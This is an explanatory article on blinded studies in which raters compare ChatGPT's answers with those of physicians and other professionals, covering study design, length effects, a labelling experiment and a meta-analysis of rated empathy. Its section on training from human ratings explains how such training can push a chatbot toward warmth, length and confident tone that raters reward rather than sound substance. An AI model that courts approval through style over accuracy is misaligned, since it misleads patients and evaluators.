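# Blinded studies in which raters prefer AI answers to expert human answers

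## How a blinded comparison of AI and expert answers works

In a blinded comparison, people judge answers to the same question without knowing who or what wrote them. Since 2023, researchers have used this method to compare chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT with physicians, newspaper columnists, crisis-line volunteers and therapists. Raters have usually scored the chatbot's answer higher. Ayers, Poliak and colleagues (2023) reported an early example in *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions*, which used patients' questions from Reddit. In *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*, Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues (2025) reviewed 15 medical studies of how empathetic the answers seemed, and the chatbot did better in 13. But in *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, three evaluators compared answers about drug treatment, and each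 preferred the physician's answer to ChatGPT's in at least 97% of 70 cases.

Raters usually prefer the chatbot's answers, and there are two possible explanations. The chatbot may give better advice, which raters notice, or it may write in a way that they would like about as much if the advice were mediocre. The first explanation concerns substance (what an answer claims, recommends and leaves out), and the second concerns style (its length, structure, tone, fluency and expressions of care). Most of the argument over these studies is about how well their designs separate the effects of substance and style.

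### From question to rating

Researchers mostly want real questions, so they take them from public forums or archives of patients' messages. *Doctor ChatGPT, Can You Help Me?* used 100 questions picked at random from a German website where patients write to specialists, 20 from each of five medical fields, and left out any that no specialist had answered. That exclusion is unavoidable, but it limits the sample to questions that some expert thought worth answering and could answer from a few lines of text. Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), who reused the Reddit material in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, also left out replies in which the physician asked for more information. Asking is often the right first step in a consultation, but a design with one question and one answer doesn't allow for it.

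The expert's answer was usually written before the study began. A physician wrote it for one person, often as a volunteer, and didn't know it would later be graded for bedside manner. Ruben and colleagues had research assistants code the Reddit replies without knowing who had written them. On a three-point scale of how hurried or rushed the replies seemed, the physicians' averaged 2.42 and the chatbot's 1.11. The study therefore compares the AI's answer with whatever an expert posted that day, which may be worse than what the same expert would write for a panel of judges.

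Researchers paste each question into a fresh chatbot session so that earlier conversations can't affect the answer. They also decide whether to add instructions. The German team ended every question with a request to write as a physician would. *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages From Patients*, a study of messages from people with cancer, used no instructions. Added instructions can change the length and tone of the answer, so two studies of "ChatGPT" may not be testing quite the same thing. The model version also matters. All 13 studies whose figures Howcroft and colleagues could pool used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, so their results apply to those models.

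Next the researchers delete phrases that reveal who wrote an answer, such as "I am an online chatbot". Most of these deletions don't change the substance of the answer. But in the cancer study the researchers also cut the chatbot's recommendations to seek professional medical advice, which did change the substance. For some patients, whether to see a doctor is the most important part of an answer. It is hard to say whether the cuts helped or hurt the chatbot, because raters might have marked it down for evasiveness or up for caution had the recommendations stayed in.

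Raters then see the two answers in random order, so that any tendency to favour the first one cancels out over many questions. They may make a forced choice, picking the better of the two answers, or use a rating scale, often from 1 to 5, to score each answer for a quality such as empathy. Some studies use both methods. An empathy score measures perceived empathy, which is how empathetic the rater finds the text, regardless of what, if anything, its author felt.

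Pairwise choices and rating scales both have faults. *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017) argues for pairwise choices because scales require careful training, and even trained raters use them differently from one another or from one day to the next, whereas picking the better of two things is easy for non-experts and generally more sensitive. But a forced choice doesn't show how good either answer is, so a vote between two good answers can look the same as a vote between two dangerous ones. Scales do record how good each answer is, but 14 of the 15 studies in Howcroft and colleagues' review measured empathy with unvalidated methods, typically a single home-made item.

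Studies use different rating scales, such as 1 to 5 or 0 to 10, so reviewers convert the differences between AI and expert scores into a common unit before combining them, as Murad, Wang and colleagues (2019) advise in *When continuous outcomes are measured using different scales*. The usual unit is the standardised mean difference, which HTA Glossary's *standardised mean difference (SMD)* defines as the difference between two means divided by an estimate of the within-group standard deviation (the typical spread of scores around their own average). Ruben and colleagues follow the common convention of calling 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width, a difference of 0.8 in the chatbot's favour means that a randomly drawn chatbot answer outscores a randomly drawn expert answer about 71% of the time.

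A standardized effect size depends on which standard deviation is used as the denominator. In Ruben and colleagues' replication of the Reddit result, the chatbot's replies averaged 3.25 for empathy and the physicians' 2.60, with standard deviations of 0.80 and 0.76. Dividing the gap of 0.65 by a typical standard deviation of 0.78 gives 0.83, a large effect. Ruben and colleagues report 0.56, a medium effect, which matches dividing the average gap by the standard deviation of the gaps between the two replies to each question. Both calculations are valid, but anyone comparing effect sizes between papers can be misled by more than the difference between "medium" and "large".

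### What blinding removes and what it leaves

Blinding removes the source label: whatever the reader hears, truly or falsely, about who wrote the answer. How much the label matters can be read off an experiment in which Ruben and colleagues varied it on purpose. They had 1,454 people in the United States each read one reply, which really came from a physician or from the chatbot, and told them that it came from a physician or from a chatbot, independently of the truth. These are the average empathy ratings, from 1 to 5:

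| | Raters believed a physician wrote it | Raters believed a chatbot wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot's text | 3.65 | 3.30 |
| Physician's text | 2.58 | 2.33 |

Changing the label (across the table) shifts the rating by about 0.3 of a point, and changing the text (down the table) shifts it by about one point. Blinding removes the effect of the label and leaves the effect of the text unchanged.

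Style could explain much of that larger effect. The research assistants found the chatbot's replies more structured, more collaborative in their language, less rushed and more likely to acknowledge the patient's feelings, and several of these differences exceeded one standard deviation. But the replies also contained more biomedical information and more encouragement to follow up, which are matters of substance. A longer answer has room for both style and substance, so it is difficult to tell which one raised the rating.

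Blinding may also fail. Harvard Health's *Can AI answer medical questions better than your doctor?* points out that AI prose does not always sound human and that the chatbot's answers were significantly longer, so evaluators could probably tell the two apart at least some of the time. This criticism is fair, but it may not explain the chatbot's lead. In the table above, believing that a chatbot had written a reply lowered the score raters gave it, so raters who guessed correctly should have given the chatbot lower scores, unless they already favored the technology.

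Researchers can measure the style of answers and adjust for its effect on votes. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) did this for Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between the answers of two anonymous chatbots. Holding length and text formatting constant changed the ranking of the models. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, added emotional tone and emojis to the style features. Arena, as the website is now called, concedes that this second analysis uses observational data, in which a positive tone may tend to go with a good answer. If so, adjusting for tone also removes some of the difference in quality. The same problem arises with length when an answer is longer because it covers more.

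### Who does the rating

Expert raters can, in principle, check the substance of an answer, but they are also the raters most likely to share a profession with the human who wrote one of the answers. They can also agree more closely on which answer is better than on what is wrong with it. In the drug-treatment study, the three evaluators' agreement about preference was close to perfect (0.943 on an index where 1 means complete agreement). Their agreement about which answers contained factual errors was only 0.486, which the paper classes as insufficient. The most senior evaluator found errors in 56% of the chatbot's answers and 17% of the physicians', while the most junior found them in 46% and 6%. All three still found more errors in the chatbot's answers than in the physicians'.

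Lay raters can judge whether an answer is clear and kind, but they usually cannot check whether it is correct. Ruben and colleagues asked theirs to imagine being the patient, but these raters were still not the recipients of the answers. A recipient is the person whose question or trouble the answer addresses, who knows whether the reply fitted the case and may find out later whether it helped. Everyone else is a third-party rater, including the 20 people with cancer on the cancer study's patient panel, because they read messages to and from other patients. All the studies that Howcroft and colleagues reviewed used third-party raters.

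The choice of raters can change the result. In Xu's 2024 study of questions about lupus, one of the 15 studies in the review, rheumatologists and patients both scored answers from 0 to 10. In English, patients scored GPT-4's answers 1.32 points higher than those written by rheumatologists, while the rheumatologists on the panel saw almost no difference (0.13). In Chinese, the rheumatologists on the panel gave GPT-4 a clear lead of 0.48 points, while the patients' difference of 0.18 could have been due to chance.

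Recipients may also weigh the qualities of an answer differently from onlookers. In *Substance over Style* (2025), people who had used five AI coaching agents ranked them separately on substance and on style, and the substance rankings followed overall preference more closely. The study included no human coach, so it provides no direct evidence about experts, but it suggests that people with a task of their own don't choose on style alone.

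### How companies train chatbots on human ratings

A chatbot starts as a language model, a program that has learned from a vast amount of text to predict what comes next. At that stage it continues text and does not really answer questions. In an example from Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a model asked to continue a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006 gave the right name, then continued with executive orders and calendar trivia.

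Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is one of the methods that turn this into a helpful-sounding reply. It means training a model to produce answers that a learned predictor of human ratings scores highly. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI did it with about 40 contractors:

1. The contractors wrote good answers to a set of prompts, and the language model GPT-3 learned to imitate them.
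2. For other prompts, the contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's own answers from best to worst. A second model, the reward model, learned from these rankings to give any answer a single number, its score.
3. The first model then produced new answers, the reward model scored them, and the training procedure made high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model of step 1.

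The link between scores and choices in step 2 is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. If answers A and B have scores rA and rB, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Suppose A scores 2.0 and B scores 0.6. The difference is 1.4, exp(−1.4) is about 0.25, and the predicted chance that a rater picks A is 1/(1 + 0.25), or 80%. Adding ten to both scores would not change this prediction, because it depends only on the difference. During training, the reward model's penalty for each pair is −ln(P), where P is the probability it gave to the contractor's actual choice. In this example, the penalty is 0.22 if the contractor picked A and 1.62 if the contractor picked B. After many thousands of pairs, the scores settle at values that give a low total penalty.

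The score r summarizes whatever influenced the raters, and the formula has no term for whether an answer is true or useful. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) states that the reward model approximates people's preferences, not the true reward, which nobody observes. It adds that pooling votes from many different raters does not produce a neutral human preference, because the result depends on whose votes were pooled and how.

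Training on raters' judgments can still make a model more truthful. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors considered truthfulness when judging answers, and the resulting InstructGPT models made up information about half as often as GPT-3 (21% against 41%) on tasks such as summarising, where everything in the output should come from the input. Lambert describes this stage of training as largely about style and preferences that are hard to quantify, but he rejects the view that it is only cosmetic.

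### The same judgement as training signal and as test

Ouyang and colleagues also used the contractors' preferences as their main measure of success. The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. A separate group, who had supplied no training data, preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate, so the model had not just learned the preferences of the 40 contractors. But these were also third-party raters, and Ouyang and colleagues note that the raters had not written the prompts and might misread what the user wanted.

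In a blinded study of physicians and ChatGPT, a person who did not ask the question reads two answers and says which is better. Although the raters are new and the setting is medical, RLHF trains a model to do well in this kind of comparison. The physician answering on the forum had no such preparation. If a chatbot regularly lost these comparisons, it would be a sign that its training had gone wrong, so a win is weaker evidence of expertise than it first appears.

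Raters' preference for AI answers can be useful evidence, depending on what raters favour. Training a model on human choices pushes it towards the qualities people choose, and the comparison then rewards those same qualities. If raters mostly choose sound advice, the comparison picks that up. If they mostly choose warmth, length and confidence, that bias affects both the training and the comparison, so it does not cancel out. There is support for each possibility. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had crowd workers and experts judge deliberately flawed answers and reported a worrying bias in their judgements. In *Correct Looks Better*, Remeli and Hardt argue that choices between pairs of answers can recover the ranking of models by accuracy. Another preference vote cannot settle which possibility holds for medical or personal advice, but checking the answers against the facts can, as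 can training models on approval and looking at what changes.

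## Patient questions on Reddit: ChatGPT against physicians

Ayers and colleagues published their comparison in April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. They wanted to help physicians with messages from patients, which had increased 1.6-fold as medicine moved online during the COVID-19 pandemic. Each message added 2.3 minutes of work. US privacy rules kept the researchers from pasting messages from clinics into ChatGPT, so they used r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum with about 474,000 members. Anyone can ask a medical question there, and moderators verify the credentials of the health professionals who volunteer answers.

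The researchers randomly selected 195 exchanges from October 2022, before ChatGPT was public, so no physician could have used it to write a reply. Each exchange consisted of one person's question and the first reply from a verified physician. In late December, the researchers pasted the full text of each question into a fresh session of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and saved the reply.

A panel of five clinicians (four physicians and a nurse practitioner) rated the replies, with three judging each exchange, for a total of 585 evaluations. They read the question and both replies, had to choose the better reply, and then scored each one from 1 to 5 for the quality of its information and for "empathy or bedside manner". In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study comparing physician and AI chatbot responses*, a set of comments for journalists, Maria Liakata, a professor of natural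 language processing, objected that asking which response is better is "rather vague". She said that language researchers usually ask separately about fluency, substance and informativeness.

### What the clinicians preferred

The raters chose the chatbot's reply in 78.6% of the evaluations. It also led on both rating scales:

| | Chatbot | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Average quality | 4.13 | 3.26 |
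| Replies of good or very good quality | 78.5% | 22.1% |
| Replies of less than acceptable quality | 2.6% | 27.2% |
| Average empathy | 3.65 | 2.15 |
| Empathetic or very empathetic replies | 45.1% | 4.6% |
| Average length in words | 211 | 52 |

On the rating scales, the average physician reply was "acceptable" in information quality and "slightly empathetic." The chatbot's lead was much larger in empathy (1.50 points) than in quality (0.87). Ayers and colleagues also reported that empathetic replies were 9.8 times as common from the chatbot. That ratio is so high mainly because very few physician replies were rated empathetic, though more than half of the chatbot's replies weren't either.

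The 95% confidence interval for the 78.6% runs from 75.0% to 81.8%, about the width expected from 585 independent judgements. But three raters who read the same two replies will often agree for the same reasons. If they always agreed, there would be only 195 independent judgements, and the margin of error would grow from about 3 percentage points to about 6, though the chatbot would still be far ahead. The interval also leaves out the bigger uncertainty of whether five other clinicians would have voted the same way.

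Replies that scored higher for quality also tended to score higher for empathy. The correlation was 0.59 for the physicians' replies and 0.32 for the chatbot's (1 would be a perfect correlation). This is consistent with two explanations. Physicians who took more trouble over a reply may have made it both more informative and kinder, or a kind tone may have made raters think better of the information. James Davenport, a professor of information technology, raised the second possibility in his comments for Science Media Centre.

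### Exchanges where the scores and the votes disagree

Ayers and colleagues published summaries of six exchanges with their scores. Two of these show that the forced choice measured something other than the quality of the information.

In one exchange, a person who had run into a metal bar and now had a lump on the head, a headache and a sore neck asked whether to see a doctor. The physician listed eight warning signs, such as vomiting and weakness in the limbs, and told the person to rush to the emergency room if any of them appeared in the next 24 hours. The chatbot gave a similar list, but also recommended having the injury examined, explained concussion, warned that symptoms can take hours or days to appear, and advised rest and staying away from contact sports. The physician's reply scored higher for quality (4.67 against 4.33), while the chatbot's scored higher for empathy (4.67 against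 2.33). All three raters preferred the chatbot's reply.

Those quality scores are averages of three whole numbers, which must have added up to 14 for the physician and 13 for the chatbot. The one-point gap is too small to show that the physician's information was better, but it means that at least one rater scored the physician's information above the chatbot's and still voted for the chatbot. Bedside manner is the obvious explanation, but there could also be a medical one. The physician advised watching for symptoms, while the chatbot advised getting an examination, which a cautious clinician could prefer.

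The opposite happened with a person who had been coughing for three to four weeks. The chatbot's reply scored slightly higher for quality (4.00 against 3.67) and empathy (3.00 against 2.67), but two of the three raters preferred the physician's. The chatbot recommended seeing a health care provider, drinking fluids and using a humidifier. The physician suggested a few days of pseudoephedrine, a decongestant, and said that if the cough got worse at night, it might be mild asthma and an inhaler could be worth trying. Perhaps the raters valued a specific idea about the cause, which neither scale measured directly. With three raters per exchange this is guesswork, but the two cases together make it hard to attribute the 78.6% to bedside manner alone or to information alone.

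### How much of the lead goes with length

The chatbot's replies were, on average, four times as long as the physicians'. The middle half of the physicians' replies ran from 17 to 62 words, compared with 168 to 245 for the chatbot's. A quarter of the physicians' replies were 17 words or shorter, although the average question was 180 words long.

Ayers and colleagues checked the effect of length by recounting the votes for only the longer physician replies. The chatbot received 78.6% of all votes, 71.4% when the physician's reply was longer than the median, and 62.0% when it was among the longest quarter.

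Percentages are awkward for judging how much of a lead has gone. Moving from 50% to 60% and moving from 89% to 99% are both steps of ten points, but the second takes a far larger change in the odds. Log-odds avoid this problem. For a share p of the votes,

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

A share of 78.6% gives odds of 0.786/0.214, or about 3.7 to 1, and the natural logarithm of those odds is 1.30. An even split would give 0. The log-odds equal the score difference rA − rB in the Bradley-Terry model, so 1.30 can be read as the distance between ChatGPT and the physicians on the scale a reward model would learn from these votes.

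| Physician replies included | Votes for the chatbot | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 78.6% | 3.7 to 1 | 1.30 |
| Longer than the median | 71.4% | 2.5 to 1 | 0.91 |
| Longest quarter | 62.0% | 1.6 to 1 | 0.49 |

Against the longest quarter of physician replies, a little over a third of the chatbot's lead remains. The three groups in the table overlap because the longest quarter is also part of the other two. If the halves and quarters are of equal size, subtraction shows that the chatbot won about 86% of votes against the shorter half of replies, about 81% against the next quarter, and 62% against the longest. In log-odds these are about 1.8, 1.4 and 0.5, so most of the fall comes between the last two groups.

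The analysis doesn't compare replies of equal length, so it doesn't show whether ChatGPT would keep its lead in such a comparison. Davenport rightly wrote for Science Media Centre that it is "not clear that an equivalent length comparison would favour ChatGPT". The longest quarter of physician replies starts at about 62 words. Its average can't be much above 175 words, because otherwise the average of all physician replies would exceed 52, and it is probably a good deal lower. Even the longest physician replies were therefore shorter on average than the chatbot's, which averaged 211 words. The 62.0% is also uncertain, since it rests on about 50 exchanges. Its confidence interval runs from 54.0% to 69.3%, or from 0.16 to 0.81 in log-odds.

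The other difficulty is that the physicians chose how much to write, and one who writes 150 words for a stranger may differ from one who writes 15 in knowledge, patience or interest in the case. *Analysis of Free Online Physician Advice Services* contains direct evidence that length is partly a personal habit. Among 21 physicians with more than 100 answers each on WebMD, a US health website, average answer length ranged from 60 to 160 words. Among 162 physicians on a second site, BeOK, it ranged from 10 to 132 words. Physicians in the same field also differed, with one ear, nose and throat specialist averaging 18.5 words and another 62. The longest quarter of the Reddit replies is therefore likely to come from a different set of physicians than the rest, and perhaps to answer a different set of questions. Some of the chatbot's losses in that quarter may be due to better physicians rather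 than longer replies.

Other studies give mixed evidence on whether raters reward length itself. In *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Generated Responses to Patient Messages*, the AI's replies averaged 1,471 characters and the clinicians' 254. Satisfaction was 3.96 for the AI's replies and 3.05 for the clinicians'. Longer clinician replies received higher satisfaction scores, but length made no significant difference among the AI's replies. Extra words may help a very short reply but stop helping once a reply is long enough. Another possible explanation is that length is a sign of effort in a human reply, whereas a chatbot writes at length whether or not it has much to offer.

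*MedArena* (2026), a comparison of AI models in which clinicians voted between answers, has a better statistical control. The preferred answers were longer, with a median of 4,386 characters against 3,804. But when the analysis also accounted for bold text, lists and other features of style, length had almost no effect, while bold text and lists still had one. An apparent preference for longer answers can therefore come from other features those answers tend to have. This result doesn't transfer well to Reddit, because the medians in *MedArena* differ by 15%, both answers come from AI models, and the clinicians weren't choosing between a paragraph and a single sentence.

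Chen, Parsa and colleagues (2024), in *Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Cancer Questions From Social Media*, compared answers of more similar length, using cancer questions from the same forum. They instructed chatbots to keep to the physicians' average of 125 words. GPT-3.5 averaged 136 words and still led by 0.25 points for quality and 0.74 for empathy. Ayers and colleagues had found leads of 0.87 and 1.50, so the lead shrank proportionally less for empathy than for quality. The questions, raters and wording of the scales also differed between the two studies, so length may not explain the whole reduction.

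Mirella Lapata, a professor of natural language processing, wrote for Science Media Centre that without a control for length we can't know whether the raters judged style or content. Such a control would help, but it would also remove some of the content. In one of the six printed exchanges, about bleach splashed into an eye, the physician wrote that it sounded as if the person would be fine, advised flushing the eye and gave the number for Poison Control. The chatbot's longer reply opened with sympathy, but it also specified rinsing for at least 15 minutes and listed the symptoms that call for urgent care. Cutting it to the physician's length would probably have removed some of this advice along with some of the sympathy. Jessica Kelley, the nurse practitioner among the raters, similarly said in UC San Diego Qualcomm Institute's *Study finds ChatGPT outperforms physicians in providing high-quality,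 empathetic advice* that the chatbot's messages often dealt with more aspects of the patient's question.

### The volunteers and the co-authors

The forum's volunteers had no medical record to consult, did not know the patient and had no duty to follow up. Ayers and colleagues name the forum setting as the main limitation and add that physicians may answer their own patients differently. They also point out that many messages to clinics are requests for other things, such as a refill, an earlier appointment or an explanation of a test result.

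In *Machine-Made Empathy?*, a letter to the journal that had published the study, Vannacci, Bonaiuti and Ravaldi (2023) observed that the physicians wrote as people do on social networks, while the chatbot used its standard conversational tone. They suggested telling the chatbot to answer like a Reddit user. That would be a fairer test of who can write more warmly under the same conventions, but it would be less informative for a clinic that wants to know what the chatbot produces by default. Asking physicians to write as they would to their own patients seems more useful, because it would show whether the low empathy scores reflect how physicians write to patients in general or only how they write on Reddit.

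All five raters were co-authors of the paper. Ayers and colleagues acknowledge that this could have biased the ratings despite the blinding. The concern is reasonable if the blinding failed, and Davenport thought that length and style "surely made it obvious in practice". A rater who hoped that chatbots would relieve physicians of answering messages could then have favoured the chatbot unintentionally. In the university's press release, one of the raters, the physician Aaron Goodman, called ChatGPT "a prescription I'd like to give to my inbox". But he said this after seeing the results, and prefaced it by saying he had never imagined he would, so the ratings may have caused his enthusiasm rather than resulted from it.

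The raters did not check the replies' accuracy separately. Ayers and colleagues write that accuracy counted as one part of the quality score and of the overall preference, and that nobody looked specifically for invented facts. In one exchange printed in the paper, a person had swallowed a toothpick. The physician replied that it had probably passed into the intestines, and that the person should go to an emergency room if their stomach hurt and mention the toothpick. The chatbot replied that someone without symptoms could safely assume the toothpick had passed through the digestive system. Davenport, who is not a physician, judged the physician's reply more accurate. All three raters preferred the chatbot's, and gave it 4.67 for quality against 3.33 for the physician's. The scores can't show whether the raters missed the difference or noticed it and thought it unimportant.

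### The same replies in front of lay readers

Giving the replies to people with no stake in the outcome can test the doubt about co-authors. Ruben and colleagues randomly selected 65 of the 195 exchanges, which were similar to the full set in length and in the clinicians' scores, and recruited readers through two online platforms for paid tasks. Each reader saw one question and one reply. This also removed the original design's side-by-side comparison, which may have hurt the physicians because a 50-word reply looks shorter next to a 200-word one.

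The experiment crossed the true author with the source label, as the first section described for empathy. The readers also rated quality, how far they trusted the reply, how much they would like a doctor to respond to them in this way, and how good the reply was overall. Here are the averages, from 1 to 5:

| | Chatbot's text, physician label | Chatbot's text, chatbot label | Physician's text, physician label | Physician's text, chatbot label |
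|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 3.65 | 3.30 | 2.58 | 2.33 |
| Quality | 4.19 | 3.94 | 3.22 | 3.10 |
| Trust | 3.94 | 3.58 | 3.12 | 2.76 |
| Would like a doctor to respond this way | 3.86 | 3.45 | 2.79 | 2.60 |
| Overall goodness | 4.05 | 3.66 | 2.95 | 2.78 |

The chatbot's text scored 0.8 to 1.0 points higher than the physician's on every measure, and labeling a text as a physician's added 0.2 to 0.4 points. The label helped both texts about equally, since no interaction between label and text was statistically significant. The two middle columns show the comparison closest to ordinary life, in which everyone knows the true author, and the chatbot's text is ahead in every row there too. So the chatbot's lead on the Reddit questions did not depend on hiding who wrote each answer, or on using raters who had helped write the paper.

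Readers rated the chatbot's text 0.8 points higher on trust, but this result calls for some caution. Ruben and colleagues did not examine clinical accuracy, and the label affected trust more than any other measure.

The size of the empathy gap is less certain than the table suggests. In the replication described earlier, the chatbot's replies averaged 3.25 for empathy, lower than both of their averages in the table, which is hard to explain if both analyses used the same ratings. The replication's gap was in the same direction but smaller, at 0.65 points instead of about 1.0.

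The analysis also excluded 41% of participants, leaving 1,454 of the 2,484 recruited. Participants had to pass an attention check, summarise the patient's question accurately and correctly recall who had supposedly written the reply. Such checks are normal for online samples, but the remaining groups were very uneven, with 978 people who had seen the physician label and only 476 who had seen the chatbot label. Ruben and colleagues don't explain the imbalance. If equal numbers started under each label, about 79% passed under the physician label and 38% under the chatbot label. People told that a chatbot had answered a question on a forum called AskDocs may have forgotten or disbelieved it.

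The exclusions give little reason to doubt the effect of the text, because almost equal numbers of people read the chatbot's text (721) and the physicians' (733). They cast more doubt on the effect of the label. The people left in the chatbot-label group had noticed and remembered the label, and they may have reacted to it more strongly than the people who dropped out. If so, the true effect of a label on an average reader would be smaller than 0.3 points.

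### What the chatbot's replies contained

In the study by Ruben and colleagues, five or six research assistants scored each reply on 13 features. On a three-point scale, the chatbot's replies averaged 1.81 for validating the patient's feelings, against 1.19 for the physicians' replies. The chatbot's replies also scored higher for reassurance (1.75 against 1.46) and biomedical information (2.07 against 1.51).

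ChatGPT's replies scored 1.28 standard deviations higher than the physicians' for biomedical information, a larger gap than for validation (0.79) or reassurance (0.44). The largest gaps were in seeming unhurried (1.82), personalised or active listening (1.57), collaborative language (1.56) and encouragement to follow up (1.44). ChatGPT and the physicians used medical jargon equally often, and the physicians used slightly more directive language.

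Several of these codes are hard to separate from the length of the reply. A 17-word reply will seem hurried whatever it contains, and it leaves the writer no room to refer to details of the question, which would show they were listening.

Ruben and colleagues also tested which features predicted the readers' empathy ratings. They grouped the codes into a few clusters and analysed the chatbot's and the physicians' replies separately. In both sets, a cluster of relationship-oriented features, such as validation, reassurance and praise for seeking help, was associated with higher ratings. A cluster of biomedical information and jargon did not significantly predict ratings in either set. Together, the clusters explained 62% of the variation in empathy ratings among physician replies but only 22% among chatbot replies.

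So perceived empathy seems to depend more on caring language than on the amount of medical content, as one would hope. However, the analysis covers only 65 replies each from the chatbot and the physicians, and it did not include length as a predictor. It also does not explain the quality ratings, in which the chatbot led by about as much among lay readers as among the clinicians.

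## Later medical studies of rated empathy and their pooled results

Ayers and colleagues had tested one chatbot on one forum, and other researchers soon made similar comparisons elsewhere. Howcroft and colleagues searched the literature in November 2024 and kept only studies that used questions or messages from real patients. Thirteen of the 15 studies they included favoured a chatbot, and the other two were both in dermatology.

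Howcroft and colleagues pooled the results of 13 studies, a slightly different set from the 13 that favoured a chatbot. They left out the study of cancer questions from Reddit because it used both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the same questions and so fitted neither of their subgroups. They also left out one of the dermatology studies, which had no usable figures. The pooled standardised mean difference was 0.87 in ChatGPT's favour (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 1.20).

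This is a large effect, meaning that ChatGPT's answer has about a 73% chance of scoring higher for empathy than a human's. Howcroft and colleagues equate it to roughly two points on a ten-point scale, which implies a standard deviation of about 2.3 points. On a five-point scale, it would be about 0.7 points, given the spread of scores in Ruben and colleagues' replication. The 73% is not comparable with the 78.6% from Reddit, because that figure counted votes for the better reply overall.

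### How far the studies disagree

These are the 13 results behind the average. A positive number means that ChatGPT's answers scored higher for empathy.

| Subject of the questions | Who wrote the human answers | Model | Standardised mean difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients' complaints | Patient relations officers | GPT-4 | 2.08 (1.27 to 2.88) |
| General health, Reddit | Physicians | GPT-3.5 | 1.91 (1.67 to 2.15) |
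| General health, German website | Physicians | GPT-4 | 1.44 (1.13 to 1.76) |
| Laboratory results | Physicians | GPT-4 | 1.44 (1.12 to 1.75) |
| Thyroid conditions | Surgeons | GPT-4 | 1.42 (0.85 to 1.99) |
| Mental health | Licensed professionals | GPT-4 | 0.97 (0.73 to 1.21) |
| Breast reconstruction | Plastic surgeons and other clinicians | GPT-4 | 0.83 (−0.09 to 1.75) |
| Autism | Physicians | GPT-4 | 0.80 (0.62 to 0.99) |
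| Hospital reception | Reception nurses | GPT-3.5, supervised | 0.79 (0.70 to 0.87) |
| Internal medicine | Physicians, nurses and frontline staff | GPT-4 | 0.48 (0.16 to 0.80) |
| Lupus | Rheumatologists | GPT-4 | 0.23 (−0.06 to 0.51) |
| Multiple sclerosis | Neurologists | GPT-3.5 | 0.15 (0.07 to 0.23) |
| Dermatology | Dermatologists | GPT-3.5 | −0.99 (−1.52 to −0.46) |

Very little of this spread is due to chance. The I² statistic, which estimates the share of the variation between studies that reflects real differences between them, is 97%. The confidence interval around 0.87 therefore says how well we know the average, and not what the next study is likely to find. For the nine GPT-4 studies, Howcroft and colleagues report that the true effects vary between studies with a variance of 0.19, which allows a rough range for a new one:

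1.03 ± 2.36 × √(0.19 + 0.16²) ≈ −0.1 to 2.1

Here 1.03 is the GPT-4 average, 0.16 is its standard error, and 2.36 is the multiplier for a 95% range with nine studies. So a new comparison using GPT-4 could plausibly find no lead, or one as big as the lead on Reddit.

The results vary partly because the studies compared AI with different groups of staff. The largest lead was over staff who handle complaints, and another lead was over reception nurses, so the pooled figure of 0.87 is not an estimate of how ChatGPT compares with doctors. In the reception study, people also supervised the model's output.

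Howcroft and colleagues count two studies, on lupus and on breast reconstruction, as favouring the chatbot, although the intervals for their standardised differences include zero. They based the count on the significance tests in the original papers but calculated the standardised differences themselves, often approximately because the papers left out standard deviations.

The GPT-4 studies averaged 1.03 (interval 0.71 to 1.35), and the four GPT-3.5 studies averaged 0.51 (−0.14 to 1.16). The difference was not statistically significant (P = .16), and the two groups also differ in specialty, raters and human comparators. The GPT-3.5 figure depends heavily on the Reddit study. A plain average of the four results is 0.47, close to the pooled value, but it falls to almost exactly zero without that study.

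Howcroft and colleagues used ROBINS-I, a standard tool for assessing bias in studies without random assignment, and judged nine of the 15 studies to be at moderate risk of bias and six at serious risk. Seven studies used a curated selection of patients' queries, and four drew on Reddit, where people often post because they can't get timely care. In nine studies, the researchers had not calculated in advance how large a sample they needed. Pooling results makes the average more precise, but it can't correct a flaw that many of the studies share, such as using human answers that weren't written to be graded.

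### Length, setting and the empathy scale

Soroudi's 2024 study, on breast reconstruction, is the only one in the review that varied length on purpose. ChatGPT wrote a full and a brief answer to each question, and medical students rated them alongside the clinicians' answers. The full answers scored significantly higher than the clinicians'. The brief answers also averaged higher, but not significantly (P = .125, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in eight). This fits the recount of the Reddit votes by length, but it is weak evidence that length explains all of ChatGPT's advantage, because the study's confidence interval is so wide that a real lead for the brief answers could easily miss significance.

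Chatbots write more than physicians unless instructed otherwise. *Comparison of Emotional Content in Text Responses From Physicians and AI Chatbots* found that the chatbots' replies were longer, more detailed and harder to read. The physicians' first reply was often a series of questions, which gives raters little basis for judging empathy.

Setting may matter as much as length. By Howcroft and colleagues' count, clinicians replied to their own patients, with access to the records, in only two of the 15 studies. In the internal medicine study, GPT-4 led by a modest 0.48. In Reynolds's 2024 dermatology study, the dermatologists led by 0.99. A doctor who knows the patient and expects to see them again can write a more personal reply than a volunteer on a forum. Two studies can't establish that setting matters, especially as the dermatology one used GPT-3.5, but they are the closest to ordinary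 care, and neither shows an AI lead close to the one in the Reddit study.

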